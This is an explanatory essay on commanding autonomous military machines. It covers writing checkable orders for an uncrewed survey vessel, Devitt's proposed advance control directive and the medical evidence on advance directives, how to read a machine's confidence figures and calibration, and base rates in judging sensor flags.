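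Without that background, a machine can follow the wording of an order but defeat its purpose. If the commander told the vessel to complete as many survey lines as possible, it would start with the shortest ones and might never reach the channel. Measures of success can have the same flaw. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues, 2026) scored how well drones covered a rectangle of ground by adding up the area each camera could see. By that formula, ten drones hovering over one spot score as well as ten spread out evenly.

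### Which principles of mission command carry over

The table below gives Bunker's ratings of what machines can do and the revised ratings from Hepworth and colleagues. The last column applies them to the survey vessel.

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues | What the commander has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No | Rely on test results instead |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, as "functional confidence" | Check the vessel's behaviour in simulation |
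| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes | Put the aims in order of priority |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes | State the result and the limits |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within set bounds | State how far the vessel may depart from the plan |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | State which losses are acceptable |

The ratings for shared understanding and risk look generous. Hepworth and colleagues point out that researchers have measured shared understanding only on the human side, and that nobody has measured or even defined the machine's part. It is hard to see, then, how a machine can already meet that standard. A machine can calculate risk, but the commander accepts it and answers for the result.

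Of the six national and NATO doctrines they compare, only the Australian Army's includes verification as a principle of mission command. Neither they nor Bunker rate machines on verification, although an officer who cannot trust a subordinate in the ordinary way needs it more than any other principle on the list.

### Rewriting the survey order

A checkable order states the purpose, the permitted and forbidden actions, where and when the vessel may operate, the conditions for stopping or contacting base, and the risk the commander accepts. An observer with a recording of the voyage should be able to tell whether the vessel obeyed each part.

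| Part | First draft | Checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Survey the coast | Measure depths for a supply ship that draws eight metres. Finish the twelve channel lines before starting any others |
| Permitted actions | None stated | Survey at up to four knots. Move up to 500 metres off a line to avoid an object, then resume the line |
| Forbidden actions | Stay out of foreign waters | Never steer within seven nautical miles of the boundary, whether surveying, avoiding an object or returning. If no other course is open, stop the engine |
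| Place and time | Over the next three weeks | Make several separate trips over the three weeks. On each trip, stay inside the marked area and start for home by the marked route no later than 72 hours after launch |
| Stopping and calling home | Take care in bad weather; come home if anything goes wrong | On the fishing ground, stop the engine and report if visibility falls below 1,000 metres. After ten minutes without contact, return by the marked route. Without a position fix, stop the engine |
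| People in difficulty | Help if you can | If a boat with people aboard has not moved for 15 minutes, send pictures and wait 300 metres away until an operator replies. Without contact, wait two hours with light and horn on, then return |
| Risk accepted | None stated | Lose the vessel or leave the survey unfinished before breaking the boundary limit or hitting a boat |

The seven-mile limit allows for the six miles the vessel could drift before a recovery boat arrived, plus one for error. The limit rules out the northernmost lines, because the vessel should not be left to decide whether completing the chart is worth risking a diplomatic incident.

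Every condition has to be something the vessel can detect. "Bad weather" became a visibility of 1,000 metres, the usual definition of fog, which only works if the vessel carries an instrument that measures visibility. The rule about people in difficulty is worse, since every angler at anchor will also trigger it. A false alarm wastes a few minutes when an operator is in contact but two hours when not, so a few anglers could use up most of a day. The commander could make the rule stricter, but would then risk abandoning somebody. Exact wording lets the commander see this error before the vessel sails, though it does not remove it.

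The rules can also conflict. If a vessel has lost contact in fog on the fishing ground, the fog rule requires it to stop, but the lost-contact rule requires it to go home. The order therefore needs to rank the rules. Here the fog rule should come first, because a moving vessel could hit a boat that its camera cannot see.

Devitt expects orders for machines to be more analytical than orders for people, with many more options and authorised decision paths. She also notes that the acceptable risk may differ. A commander who would not send a person to photograph an enemy position may be willing to lose a small drone to get the pictures.

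An order can include exact numbers and still be incomplete. In Hepworth and colleagues' casualty evacuation story, the vehicle slows down to raise less dust before it reaches the fallen tree, which adds 2% to 3% to the journey. The order does not specify whether that delay counts towards the 5% that triggers a notification, or whether the vehicle should wait for an answer after notifying the commander. It also does not cover a failed message, and in the story the message fails. With one more sentence about what to do without a reply, the vehicle would not have had to infer what the commander wanted.

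### Giving the order in ordinary language

With a language model, a commander might be able to skip this drafting and explain the mission much as they would to the lieutenant. Iannoli and colleagues tested this with six models, which controlled ten simulated drones in real time without human help. They ran each mission ten times per model.

In one mission, the drones had to take up positions over the rectangle, land and switch off. With a planning tool to choose the positions, GLM 4.7 succeeded in all ten runs and GPT-5.2 in two. GPT-5.2 repeatedly got the drones into position but then failed to land and switch off every one. The standing instructions covered safe termination, and the software reminded a model that tried to finish while drones were still in the air.

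Another mission had an exact rule. The drones collected readings from ground sensors, and the model had to start irrigation if average humidity was low enough or the temperature high enough. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 each collected all the readings in nine runs out of ten but made the right decision in only four. GPT-5.2 tended to irrigate when it should not have, while DeepSeek tended not to irrigate when it was needed.

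Much stronger models have appeared since, so these success rates are a poor guide to what a new system would achieve. The type of failure still matters to a commander, because the models failed at instructions that a person would call clear. Landing the drones and comparing two numbers with a threshold required no military culture or common sense. Writing an order that can be checked lets a commander see when a machine has disobeyed, but it does not prevent the disobedience.

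One precaution is to put ordinary software between the model and the machine. In *CommandSwarm*, Majeed and Majid (2026) used small language models to turn plain-language orders into behaviour trees, which are branching sets of instructions for a swarm. A safety filter screened the orders, and a parser rejected any action that was not on an approved list. They conclude that both checks remain necessary, however well the model writes. Such a parser would stop the survey vessel from attempting something it cannot do, but it would still accept an instruction to survey the wrong bay, because that instruction is valid.

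Giving orders by voice adds further errors. Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, generated synthetic commands to drones in 11 accents. Their best version corrected for words that sound alike, such as "drone too" for "drone two", but identified both the right action and the right drone only 70.5% of the time in clean audio and 62.9% in noise. Its rate of wrongly executing critical commands, such as abort or land, was 7.4% in clean audio and 15.3% in noise. The test was harsh, since the researchers deliberately left out the drone's name in 15% of commands and corrupted others, and some of the synthetic speech was hard even for people to follow.

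Some of the confusion came from meaning rather than sound. "Abort" makes a drone return or land, while "suspend" makes it hover, and the model could interpret "halt" as either. Ameri and colleagues recommend exact definitions with examples, and their design requires an operator to confirm critical commands even when the model's confidence is high. "Stop" is just as ambiguous for the survey vessel, since it could mean cutting the engine, holding position or giving up the survey, so the rewritten order mentions the engine. Nobody can confirm a command once the vessel is out of contact, so the definitions must be right before it leaves.

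Another approach is interactive machine learning, in which people guide software through demonstrations, corrections or ratings instead of describing their intent. An officer might compare pairs of simulated tracks until the software learned which ones the officer preferred. This could capture good seamanship that the officer recognises but cannot put into words. But the software has to generalise from the cases it was shown, and the officer cannot read what it has learned before signing for it.

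According to *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (Madison, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), a research agenda from US Army scientists, researchers do not yet know how best to combine different kinds of feedback, infer intentions for long and complicated plans, or reconcile conflicting advice from several people. Most existing methods take feedback from one person or treat a group as if it were one person, so they are a poor fit for a headquarters.

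### Checking behaviour before departure

A human subordinate usually confirms an order with a back brief, repeating the task and its limits to the commander. The vehicle in the evacuation story does the same. A back brief is a weak test for a machine, because a language model can restate an order fluently and then leave the drones in the air, so the commander needs to see what the machine would do.

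For the survey vessel, an engineer would load the order into a simulator that runs the vessel's own control software. The commander would write down the expected behaviour for each case before watching it, since almost any track can look reasonable afterwards. The first case is an uneventful voyage. The next cases test either side of each limit, such as visibility of 1,100 and 900 metres, and are followed by cases in which two rules conflict. The last cases should be situations that the order does not mention, such as a diver's flag or a patrol boat that signals the vessel to stop. If the vessel does something unexpected, the order may be wrong or the software may not follow it, and the commander has to find out which before changing either.

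Showing that an accident is rare takes many simulated runs. A commander who will accept at most one collision in 1,000 voyages needs about 3,000 simulated voyages without a collision to be 95% confident that the vessel meets that standard. The result holds only for the mix of weather and traffic in the simulator.

### The advance control directive

The order and the results of these checks would go into Devitt's advance control directive. She gives nine indicative contents and leaves the details to each state:

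1. a general description of the machine, including its range, sensors and vulnerabilities;
2. the operating conditions it needs, such as terrain, weather and a supporting team;
3. the types of mission authorised, with their parameters;
4. the legal obligations and other rules that govern its use;
5. the commander's goals, risk preferences, values and direction;
6. who is responsible for functions the manufacturer designed, for behaviour the commander authorised, and for any tasks of subordinates nearby;
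7. safety procedures;
8. arrangements for managing and retrieving a damaged machine;
9. the records it must keep for later review.

The rewritten survey order would supply most of items 3 and 5, and its seven-mile limit depends on the recovery arrangements in item 8. The list lacks an expiry date and a requirement to sign the directive again after a software update. Devitt describes planning as iterative, but a directive that remains valid after the software has changed authorises a machine that nobody has tested.

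She also takes from medicine the idea that consent must be informed. If the manufacturer had not disclosed that the vessel returns in a straight line, the commander's signature would not genuinely authorise that route.

Devitt describes how eight functions of command, identified by the military historian Martin van Creveld, would change. People would perform each function in advance, and the machine would perform a narrower version while out of contact.

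| Van Creveld's function | People, before deployment | Machine, out of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Collect information | Assemble past data on forces, weather and terrain | Sense current conditions and note differences from those data |
| Store, filter and display it | Build a digital model of the area | Process the information on board |
| Assess the situation | Work through scenarios with experts | Compare the situation with the directive's scenarios |
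| Analyse objectives and alternative means | Compare the means in simulation | Use the authorised means, given their current chance of success |
| Decide | Set the options and what triggers them | Choose among them as conditions change, for instance after losing fuel |
| Plan | Set the sequence of actions | Follow the sequence |
| Send orders and verify understanding | Write the orders and test them in simulation | Carry them out within the limits |
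| Monitor | Adjust the limits after simulated runs | Record events and report when contact returns |

Most of the judgement moves into the middle column, but part of assessing the situation does not, because the vessel still has to recognise which scenario it is in. If it misidentifies a stranded boat on camera as driftwood, it will not apply the paragraph about people in difficulty, however carefully the commander drafted it.

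No state appears to have adopted the directive. In a 2023 case study of Australia, Devitt noted that the country had not committed to the concept. In April 2026, Hepworth and colleagues still discussed the directive only as her proposal. Parts of it exist under other names. In 2019, Australia told a meeting on autonomous weapons that its authorities choose a weapon's operating parameters before deployment and settle targeting permissions and rules of engagement before use. The directive would put such decisions in one document that a commander signs.

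### How well advance directives work in medicine

Advance directives, on which Devitt modelled her document, have a poor record. *Advance Directives/Care Planning*, an editorial by the palliative care physician R. Sean Morrison (2020), cites 80 systematic reviews covering more than 1,660 studies. The reviews found only limited, low-quality evidence that advance directives and the planning around them change outcomes for patients, families or health services. *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?* (Morrison, Meier and Arnold, 2021) adds five large randomised trials with about 15,000 participants in total. The trials found no meaningful difference in patients' use of health care, their quality of life, or whether their care matched their goals.

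Montgomery, Hickman and colleagues, in *Response to Morrison, Advance Directives/Care Planning*, share Morrison's disappointment with the research but call his conclusions faulty. Morrison and Hickman later joined Periyakoil, von Gunten and two others in writing *Caught in a Loop with Advance Care Planning and Advance Directives* (2022), which concedes the main point, that three decades of research have not shown that planning gets patients the care they want. The paper adds that planning may reduce the grief of those who decide for them.

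Results look better for some narrower groups. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and effectiveness of advance care planning in hospitalized older adults*, reviewed 11 studies of patients with chronic heart failure and found that planning made them more likely to choose and receive hospice care. *Advance directives among cognitively impaired persons who had an amyloid PET scan* cites reviews that link planning for people with dementia to fewer hospital admissions and closer agreement about care. These findings support Devitt's reply that a machine can be limited to functions for which planning works, but only modestly, because choosing hospice care is not the same as getting the care one wanted.

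The reasons for failure matter more to a commander than the overall result. Morrison, Meier and Arnold list eight steps needed for success. Patients must know their goals and which treatments would serve them in a hypothetical future, clinicians must draw this out, and somebody must write it down. The document or a surrogate must be available when needed, with the patient's wishes unchanged. The surrogate must choose as the patient would have, clinicians must read the document and then honour it, and the health system must provide the resources. If each step independently succeeded 90% of the time, all eight would succeed only 43% of the time.

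A machine removes several of these steps, because once an engineer has loaded the directive, nobody can misplace it or neglect to read it. The medical trials compared whole programmes of planning with usual care, so they do not show how many failures came from lost or ignored paperwork and how many from poor foresight. This makes them weaker evidence against Devitt's proposal than they first appear.

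The first step is still as hard as ever, because the commander has to decide what to want in situations that have not happened yet. Morrison notes that the preferences people state while healthy often fail to reflect the complexity and emotion of the real decision. Devitt counts it as an advantage that the machine will not change its mind, but the commander may want to change the orders. Suppose headquarters sends the supply ship to another port on the second day of the survey. The survey vessel, out of contact, keeps charting a channel that nobody needs. That wastes fuel, but a torpedo sent to disable a ship just before a ceasefire would also continue its mission after the ceasefire began.

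As a remedy, Morrison, Meier and Arnold prefer appointing a trusted surrogate and improving the decisions people make at the time. A machine's natural surrogate is an officer on a radio link, but the directive is meant for situations in which the machine can't reach that officer. The alternative is to make the machine the surrogate, which is roughly what Hepworth and colleagues do when their vehicle works out what the commander would have wanted. Human surrogates find this difficult even when they have discussed the patient's wishes, and the evidence that a vehicle could do it comes from a work of fiction.

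Restricting the machine is therefore good enough when it can do something safe in situations the directive does not cover. The survey vessel can stop its engine if it has seven miles of clear water. But stopping a vehicle that carries a badly wounded soldier may kill the soldier, and pausing a cyber defence may let an intruder through. The commander then has to give the machine some discretion or accept the harm its inaction would cause, and adding clauses to the directive does not avoid that choice.

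## Reading a machine's report of its own confidence

The order for the survey vessel works only if the vessel can distinguish a stranded boat from driftwood, and its software will usually attach a number to that judgement. Commanders on land will get such numbers too, for example when an uncrewed ground vehicle sends back a picture captioned "enemy truck, 95%". That 95% could be any of at least four different figures, and the caption does not show which.

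### Four figures that can all read "95%"

A machine's report of its own confidence is most likely a score from a classifier, which is software that assigns a picture to a category. Engineers train it on thousands of pictures that people have labelled, adjusting its settings until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. It then gives each new picture a score between 0 and 1 for each category. A score of 0.95 for "truck" means that "truck" fits far better than the alternatives, based on the patterns in the training pictures. Devitt points out that this score reflects only the model's objective function, the measure of fit that the engineers optimised, and not necessarily the real world.

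Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, illustrate the difference with a curve fitted to eleven points. Where the points are close together, the curve estimates the values between them well. Across a wide gap, it still gives a value for every position, but that value can be far from the true one. Similarly, a classifier returns a score even for an object unlike anything in its training pictures, and that score can be high.

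The 95% could instead be a success rate from past tests. Engineers set aside some of the labelled pictures before training and afterwards count how many the classifier gets right. Like the survey vessel's trials in a sheltered bay, a score of 95 out of 100 may be a poor guide to other conditions. The rate is also an average, so it is the same for a sharp picture as for a blurred one. And because 100 pictures is a small test, a classifier with a true success rate of 89% or 98% could plausibly have produced the same result.

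A system with a high success rate can also give poor results when a task needs many correct answers in a row. Stadelmann and colleagues describe inspection software that is right on 95% of images but examines some objects in as many as 30 images. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 30 images is 1 − 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or 78.5%. About one such object in five would come through without an error, so their conclusion that one should expect a wrong result every time is too strong. A commander who needs all 30 vehicles in a column identified correctly faces the same odds if the software is equally accurate on each vehicle.

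If a language model wrote the caption, the 95% may be just part of its text. Such a model learns to produce plausible words, and it produces "95% certain" the same way unless its developers have tied its stated certainty to how often it is right. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a model that read about a surgeon who was a boy's father and answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. "Mother" is the right answer to an almost identical riddle that is common online. Newer models may well get the father version right, but a fluent statement of confidence can be wrong for the same reason.

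Finally, the number could be the forecast probability that the vehicle will complete its task. The planning software simulates the drive 100 times, and the vehicle reaches the end of its route in 95 of the runs. This figure is unrelated to the truck, but a crowded display could easily show the two side by side.

### Measuring the gap between stated and actual

To find out whether a classifier's scores can serve as probabilities, engineers compare them with what the objects turned out to be. They sort the reports into bands by stated confidence and find the gap in each band between the average stated confidence and the share of correct reports. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more reports. The result is the expected calibration error:

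error = sum over all bands of (reports in band ÷ all reports) × |share correct − average stated confidence|

Here is an invented example with 1,000 reports from the truck detector.

| Average stated confidence | Reports | Correct | Share correct | Gap (points) | Gap × share of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 340 | 85% | 10 | 4.0 |
| 85% | 300 | 234 | 78% | 7 | 2.1 |
| 75% | 200 | 144 | 72% | 3 | 0.6 |
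| 55% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 778 | | | 7.2 |

The expected calibration error is 7.2 percentage points. That average does not show the 10-point gap in the top band, which contains the reports a commander is most likely to act on. It also does not show that the detector is overconfident in the top three bands and underconfident in the lowest.

Engineers can reduce calibration error without retraining the classifier. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, did so for a network that forecast rain in Australia. They used isotonic regression, which replaces each score with how often scores at that level proved right in past cases, without reversing the order of any two scores. The calibration error fell from 8.9 points to 0.8, while the share of correct forecasts barely changed (79.5% before, 79.7% after).

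The correction is valid only for the mix of conditions in the data used to calculate it. Suppose 40 of the 400 reports in the top band came from foggy days, and only 10 of those were correct. The other 360, in clear weather, were correct 330 times, or 92%. An engineer who recalibrates on all 400 will make the detector display 85%. That is too low in clear weather and 60 points too high in fog, although the band's calibration error across all 400 reports is now zero.

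### Fog and cardboard wheels

Devitt gives two examples of false confidence. In one, a detector that works well in normal light may mistake every vehicle in fog for a truck. In the other, there are no trucks, but an adversary has made cardboard cut-outs of wheels to fool the sensor. In both cases, the detector may still report 95% confidence.

A commander can often see fog, and can have engineers test the detector in it. Deception is harder to allow for because the opponent chooses what to put in front of the detector. An opponent who obtains a similar detector can try cut-outs until one scores 95%, so a high score may be what the decoy was built to produce. Past tests will not reveal this weakness unless the testers used equally good decoys.

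Devitt wants the makers of such systems to ensure that commanders know when a reading is likely to be untrustworthy, but she doubts that this is always feasible. Others have compared the task to the problem in cognitive science of working out which of countless features of a situation are relevant, a problem that may have no solution. Stadelmann and colleagues list partial remedies, such as training several networks and checking whether their outputs differ, or having the software flag unfamiliar inputs. These methods take computing power and expertise, and many commercial products lack them. A system that has them can still report high confidence in a wrong answer, because several networks trained on the same photographs may well all accept the same cardboard wheel as real.

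Sensors of different kinds help more, because cardboard that looks like a wheel on camera will not give off the heat of an engine. But Devitt warns that a creative adversary can plant false evidence for several kinds of sensor at once.

### How a machine can forecast its own success

A group centred on the University of Colorado Boulder has worked for years on the forecast of completing a task. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents*, used the example of an uncrewed vehicle that leads a convoy through a road network while a hostile pursuer hunts for it. In the fullest account of the method, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, turned the convoy into a doughnut delivery truck and the pursuer into a motorcycle gang. The method divides a machine's confidence into five factors,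 which for the survey vessel would be as follows:

1. **Alignment with the user's intent.** Do the goals in the vessel's software match what the commander wanted?
2. **Model and data validity.** Do the currents, weather and traffic in its software match the real ones?
3. **Solver quality.** Planning software rarely has time to find the best plan, so how good is the approximate plan it settles for?
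4. **Expected outcome assessment.** If the vessel follows this plan, how will the results compare with the commander's standard?
5. **Historical performance.** How have this vessel and others like it done on similar missions?

Outcome assessment starts with a standard that the user sets, the worst result that would still be acceptable. The software then simulates the mission many times. It works out the average amount by which the runs beat the standard, counting a run that misses it as zero, and the average amount by which they fall short, counting a run that meets it as zero. If G is the average gain and L the average shortfall, then

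confidence = (G − L) ÷ (G + L)

The full formula also has an adjustable exponent, set to 1 here, that makes the scale steeper. The result ranges from −1, when every run falls short of the standard, to +1, when every run beats it.

Suppose the commander wants at least 12 survey lines from a trip. In 80 of 100 simulated trips the vessel completes 15 lines, and in the other 20 fog limits it to six. The average gain is 0.8 × 3, or 2.4 lines, and the average shortfall is 0.2 × 6, or 1.2 lines. The confidence is the gain minus the shortfall, divided by their sum, which is 1.2 ÷ 3.6, or 0.33. If the commander asks for 14 lines instead, the gain falls to 0.8 and the shortfall rises to 1.6, so the confidence becomes −0.33. The vessel and the sea are the same in both cases, so the number means little to anyone who does not know how many lines the commander asked for.

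The score of 0.33 is also not a probability, and plans with different chances of success can share it. In the first case the vessel has an 80% chance of completing 12 lines. Another plan might yield 16 lines half the time and 10 lines the other half. Its average gain is 2 and its average shortfall is 1, so it also scores 0.33, but it has only a 50% chance of meeting the standard. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and offer several ways to address it. One is to count only how often the runs meet or miss the standard, which would give the first plan 0.6 and the second 0. Another is to score different outcomes separately. The survey commander would need separate scores because a good count of lines could otherwise hide a crossed boundary.

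Israelsen and colleagues work out only outcome assessment and solver quality in detail. For solver quality, they compare the results of the machine's plan with those of a slower planner they trust. Since running the slower planner every time would defeat the purpose, they train software to predict its results. The commander has to read the two factors together. If the machine's planner runs out of time and produces a bad plan, outcome assessment correctly forecasts failure, but a commander who sees only that forecast may wrongly conclude that the mission is too hard.

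The paper offers ideas and lists difficulties for the other three factors. One is the validity of the machine's model of the world, which fog and decoys undermine. Anything missing from that model is also missing from the simulated trips. The method also largely assumes that the machine's perception is accurate. A ground vehicle could therefore report high confidence in a plan to avoid enemy trucks without allowing for the chance that its detector cannot recognise one.

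*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* describes a partial remedy. While a small wheeled robot drives, its software keeps comparing its actual position with the one the simulation predicted. If the two differ too much, the software adds detected obstacles to its map and forecasts the outcome again. In simulated tests, the robot's confidence started high, dropped after about 20 seconds when the robot reached rough ground missing from its map, and fell almost to zero after about 40 seconds when the robot reached a wall. Each comparison took 0.003 seconds, but each new forecast took 46 seconds. A forecast that slow would be acceptable on a slow survey but useless in a cyber defence. The software also compared only the robot's position, so a cardboard truck beside the road would not trigger a new forecast, because it would not push the robot off course.

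### What operators do with such forecasts

In a trial that Israelsen and colleagues summarise, 255 people recruited online acted as dispatchers for the delivery truck. They saw a map and decided whether to authorise or cancel each run. They earned money for successful deliveries, lost a lot if the gang caught the truck and lost a little for cancelling. The group that received both outcome and solver reports, translated into words, did significantly better than the groups that received one or neither, and trusted the truck slightly more.

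Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, also tested what happens when the reports are worthless. Their 155 online participants guided a simulated robot across a mostly dark map with hidden craters, and could steer it themselves, let it drive, or abort. On some tasks the robot first rated its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". The ratings came from 100 simulated runs for some participants and were random for others, and no participant knew which kind they were getting.

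Participants failed significantly less often with genuine confidence ratings than with none. They also aborted more often, so some of the avoided failures were missions they gave up. They did more of the steering themselves when the robot reported low confidence, but they tended to follow its ratings whether or not these were accurate. An inaccurate confidence report can therefore mislead an operator who would benefit from an accurate one, and at first the operator cannot tell which kind it is.

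### Learning to correct a machine's confidence

An operator who later finds out what happened might learn to discount the reports. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people recruited online. On each of 50 trials, a participant watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's verdict on which colour had more dots and its confidence to the nearest 10%. The participant judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The two colours had equal numbers of dots, so watching them did not help. The AI was right half the time, and participants could do better than chance only by learning how its confidence related to its accuracy.

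Each participant met one of four patterns. The table gives the best rule for each and the participants' accuracy at the start and end.

| AI's confidence | Best rule | First 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Trust it above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Trust it above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Trust it above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Trust it below 50% | 42% | 69% |

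People corrected for the AI's overconfidence and underconfidence within minutes. They found it much harder to correct for a reversed pattern, in which low confidence meant that the AI was probably right. In the group shown that pattern, 44% of participants did not get above 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model that has two adjustable quantities, a person's baseline trust (b) and their sensitivity to the AI's confidence (w). It uses log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by its complement, which is zero at 50%:

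log-odds that the person thinks the AI is right = b + w × log-odds of the AI's stated confidence

After each trial, both quantities shift in proportion to how wrong the person was. On average, people began with a baseline trust of 0.6, so they took a report of 50% to mean a 65% chance of being right. By the end, those with the overconfident AI had a baseline of −1.9 and took the same report to mean about 13%. Under the reversed pattern, successful learners ended up with a negative sensitivity, while those who failed to learn had a sensitivity of almost exactly zero, meaning they had stopped using the AI's confidence.

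The experiment made learning unusually easy. Feedback was instant, and Li and Steyvers generated the confidence figures so that those for right and wrong answers hardly overlapped. Someone who knew the pattern could have judged 97% of trials correctly. Under their settings, even the "standard" AI was not strictly calibrated, since it was right more than 99% of the time when it reported 70% confidence. Few detectors give confidence figures that separate right answers from wrong ones so cleanly, and when the figures overlap, a person needs many more cases to find the best rule for telling them apart.

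Commanders also lose much of the feedback in war. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when the truth arrives late or never. A commander may hear days later that a "truck" was a tractor, or may never hear. The feedback that does arrive is also lopsided. If a patrol inspects only the contacts that the detector scores at 80% or more, the commander may learn that the detector is overconfident at that level, but not how many real trucks it scored at 40%.

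Deception can produce the reversed pattern in the field. Suppose an enemy sets out 30 good decoys, which the detector scores at 95%, and hides 10 real trucks under nets, which it scores at 40%. The high-scoring contacts are then decoys and the low-scoring ones are real. People in the experiment learned this pattern least well, even with 50 immediate corrections, and in the field it could arise overnight in an area where the detector had been reliable. A commander who sends patrols to check a few of the low-scoring contacts, as well as the high-scoring ones, has some chance of noticing the change.

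### Whether better calibration changes decisions

If people adjust so slowly in the field, it seems better for engineers to calibrate the machine. Nizri and colleagues tested whether calibration changes what people do. They showed 150 people rain forecasts and asked how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 people played loan officers and rated how likely they were to approve each loan, before and after seeing a prediction of whether the borrower would repay. Everyone worked through 20 cases and learned the outcome of each. Some saw the network's raw probabilities and others saw calibrated ones.

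Calibration alone barely changed how closely people's decisions followed the displayed probabilities. The link was marginally stronger for rain and slightly weaker for loans. Reported trust did not change significantly either. With only 30 or 35 people per version, the study could have missed a small effect. The raw forecasts were also off by only about nine points on average, which is hard to notice in 20 cases.

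Deliberately distorting the figures did change decisions. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh risks, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and very low ones as higher. Nizri and colleagues compensated by exaggerating the calibrated figures, using a formula that displays a true 80% as about 94%. In both experiments, people's decisions then followed the predictions significantly more closely than with calibration alone.

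That is a poor reason to give commanders exaggerated figures. The experiment measured agreement with the display, and following a display more closely helps only if the display is accurate. An officer who sees 94% and plans for six false reports in 100 will get 20. Staff who combine the figure with other evidence will carry the error into every later step, and an experienced officer who has already learned to adjust for the machine will adjust twice. If a supplier does exaggerate the displayed figure, the true one should be available beside it.

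### Language models that guess

A confidence figure would matter less if a machine reliably declined to answer when it lacked the correct answer. Language models differ in how reliably they do this. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, in which a model may decline to answer. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the firm measures the share it answered wrongly instead of declining, and calls this the hallucination rate.

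The test's overall score adds points for correct answers and deducts points for wrong ones. In one set of the firm's standings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 44, one point ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Fable had the highest share of correct answers, 67%, but Astra scored higher because it gave fewer wrong answers.

Suppose two models can each correctly answer 600 questions out of 1,000. The first has a hallucination rate of 60%, so it answers 240 of the other 400 wrongly and declines the rest, which makes 29% of its answers false. The second has a rate of 5%, so it gets 20 wrong, or about 3% of its answers. An intelligence officer who cannot check the answers would be much better off with the second model, although both can correctly answer the same number of questions.

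A low rate is not enough by itself, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The lowest rate in the same standings, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The test also covers factual questions, not pictures of trucks, so a headquarters would have to repeat it with questions from its own work, including some that can't be answered from the material it gives the model.

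### Questions to ask of any confidence figure

1. **What is it 95% of?** The staff should be able to say whether the number is a classifier's score, a test result, a language model's wording or a forecast of completing the task.
2. **Who set the standard for success?** A forecast is useful only if the commander would have chosen the same one.
3. **How many cases lie behind it?** With 1,900 correct out of 2,000, instead of 95 out of 100, the plausible range for the true rate narrows to between about 94% and 96%. Devitt recommends showing commanders a range for this reason, though she cites research suggesting that talk of uncertainty can delay their decisions.
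4. **How often were reports at this level correct in conditions like today's?** An average over all levels and all weathers does not answer this.
5. **Which version of the software do the tests describe?** An update can change both the scores and their meaning.
6. **Could an opponent have arranged what the sensor sees?** Cardboard is cheap, so the answer will often be yes.
7. **Can the system report that it does not know?** If it has to choose between "truck" and "car", it will call a tractor one or the other.
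8. **Has anyone altered the number for display?** The alteration might be a recalibration or an exaggeration.
9. **Does anyone check the reports that nobody acted on?** Without such checks, the commander will not find out what the machine misses.

Staff can answer most of these questions before a deployment and keep the answers next to the display, but the day's conditions and the chance of deception have to be judged when the report arrives. If nobody knows how often such reports have been correct, the commander can still use the scores to decide which contacts to inspect first, but should not use them to estimate how many are trucks. Where decoys are likely, the contacts inspected first should include some with low scores.

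## Combining reports, base rates and costs into a decision

The last ability on Devitt's list is probabilistic reasoning, and a commander needs it even when the test records are good. Suppose a detector at a roadside sensor post flags vehicles it classifies as military. In tests under similar conditions, it flagged 90% of military vehicles and 5% of civilian ones. It now flags a lorry. The commander cannot work out how likely the lorry is to be military from the test results alone, because the answer also depends on how much of the traffic on this road is military.

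### What a single flag is worth

That share is the base rate. If it is 10%, then 100 of the next 1,000 vehicles will be military, and the detector will flag 90 of them. It will also flag 45 of the 900 civilian vehicles. Of the 135 flagged vehicles, 90 are military, so a flagged vehicle has a 67% chance of being military. On a road where only 2% of the traffic is military, the detector will flag 18 of 20 military vehicles and 49 of 980 civilian ones, so the chance is 27%. The detector has the same error rates on both roads, but on the second, nearly three in four flagged vehicles are civilian.

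This calculation is Bayes' rule:

chance of military, given a flag = (base rate × share of military vehicles flagged) ÷ share of all vehicles flagged

On the first road that is (0.10 × 0.90) ÷ 0.135, or 0.67. The rule is easier to use in a hurry when it is written in odds:

odds after the flag = odds before × (share of military vehicles flagged ÷ share of civilian vehicles flagged)

For this detector, the last term is 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18. At a base rate of 10%, the odds are 1 to 9 before a flag and 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, after it. At a base rate of 2%, the odds are 1 to 49 before a flag and 18 to 49 after it.

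The usual mistake is to ignore the base rate and conclude that, because the detector flags 90% of military vehicles, 90% of flagged vehicles are military.

Staff can get a base rate from sources such as checkpoint records or an hour of counting, but it has to fit the road and time in question. Traffic that is 2% military by day may be 30% military after curfew, and last week's count no longer applies if the enemy has begun moving a brigade. If engineers calibrated the display on a road with 10% military traffic, its "67%" already includes that base rate, and staff who apply it again will count it twice. On a road with 2% military traffic, the same display will still show 67% until somebody corrects it to 27%.

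### Adding a second sensor

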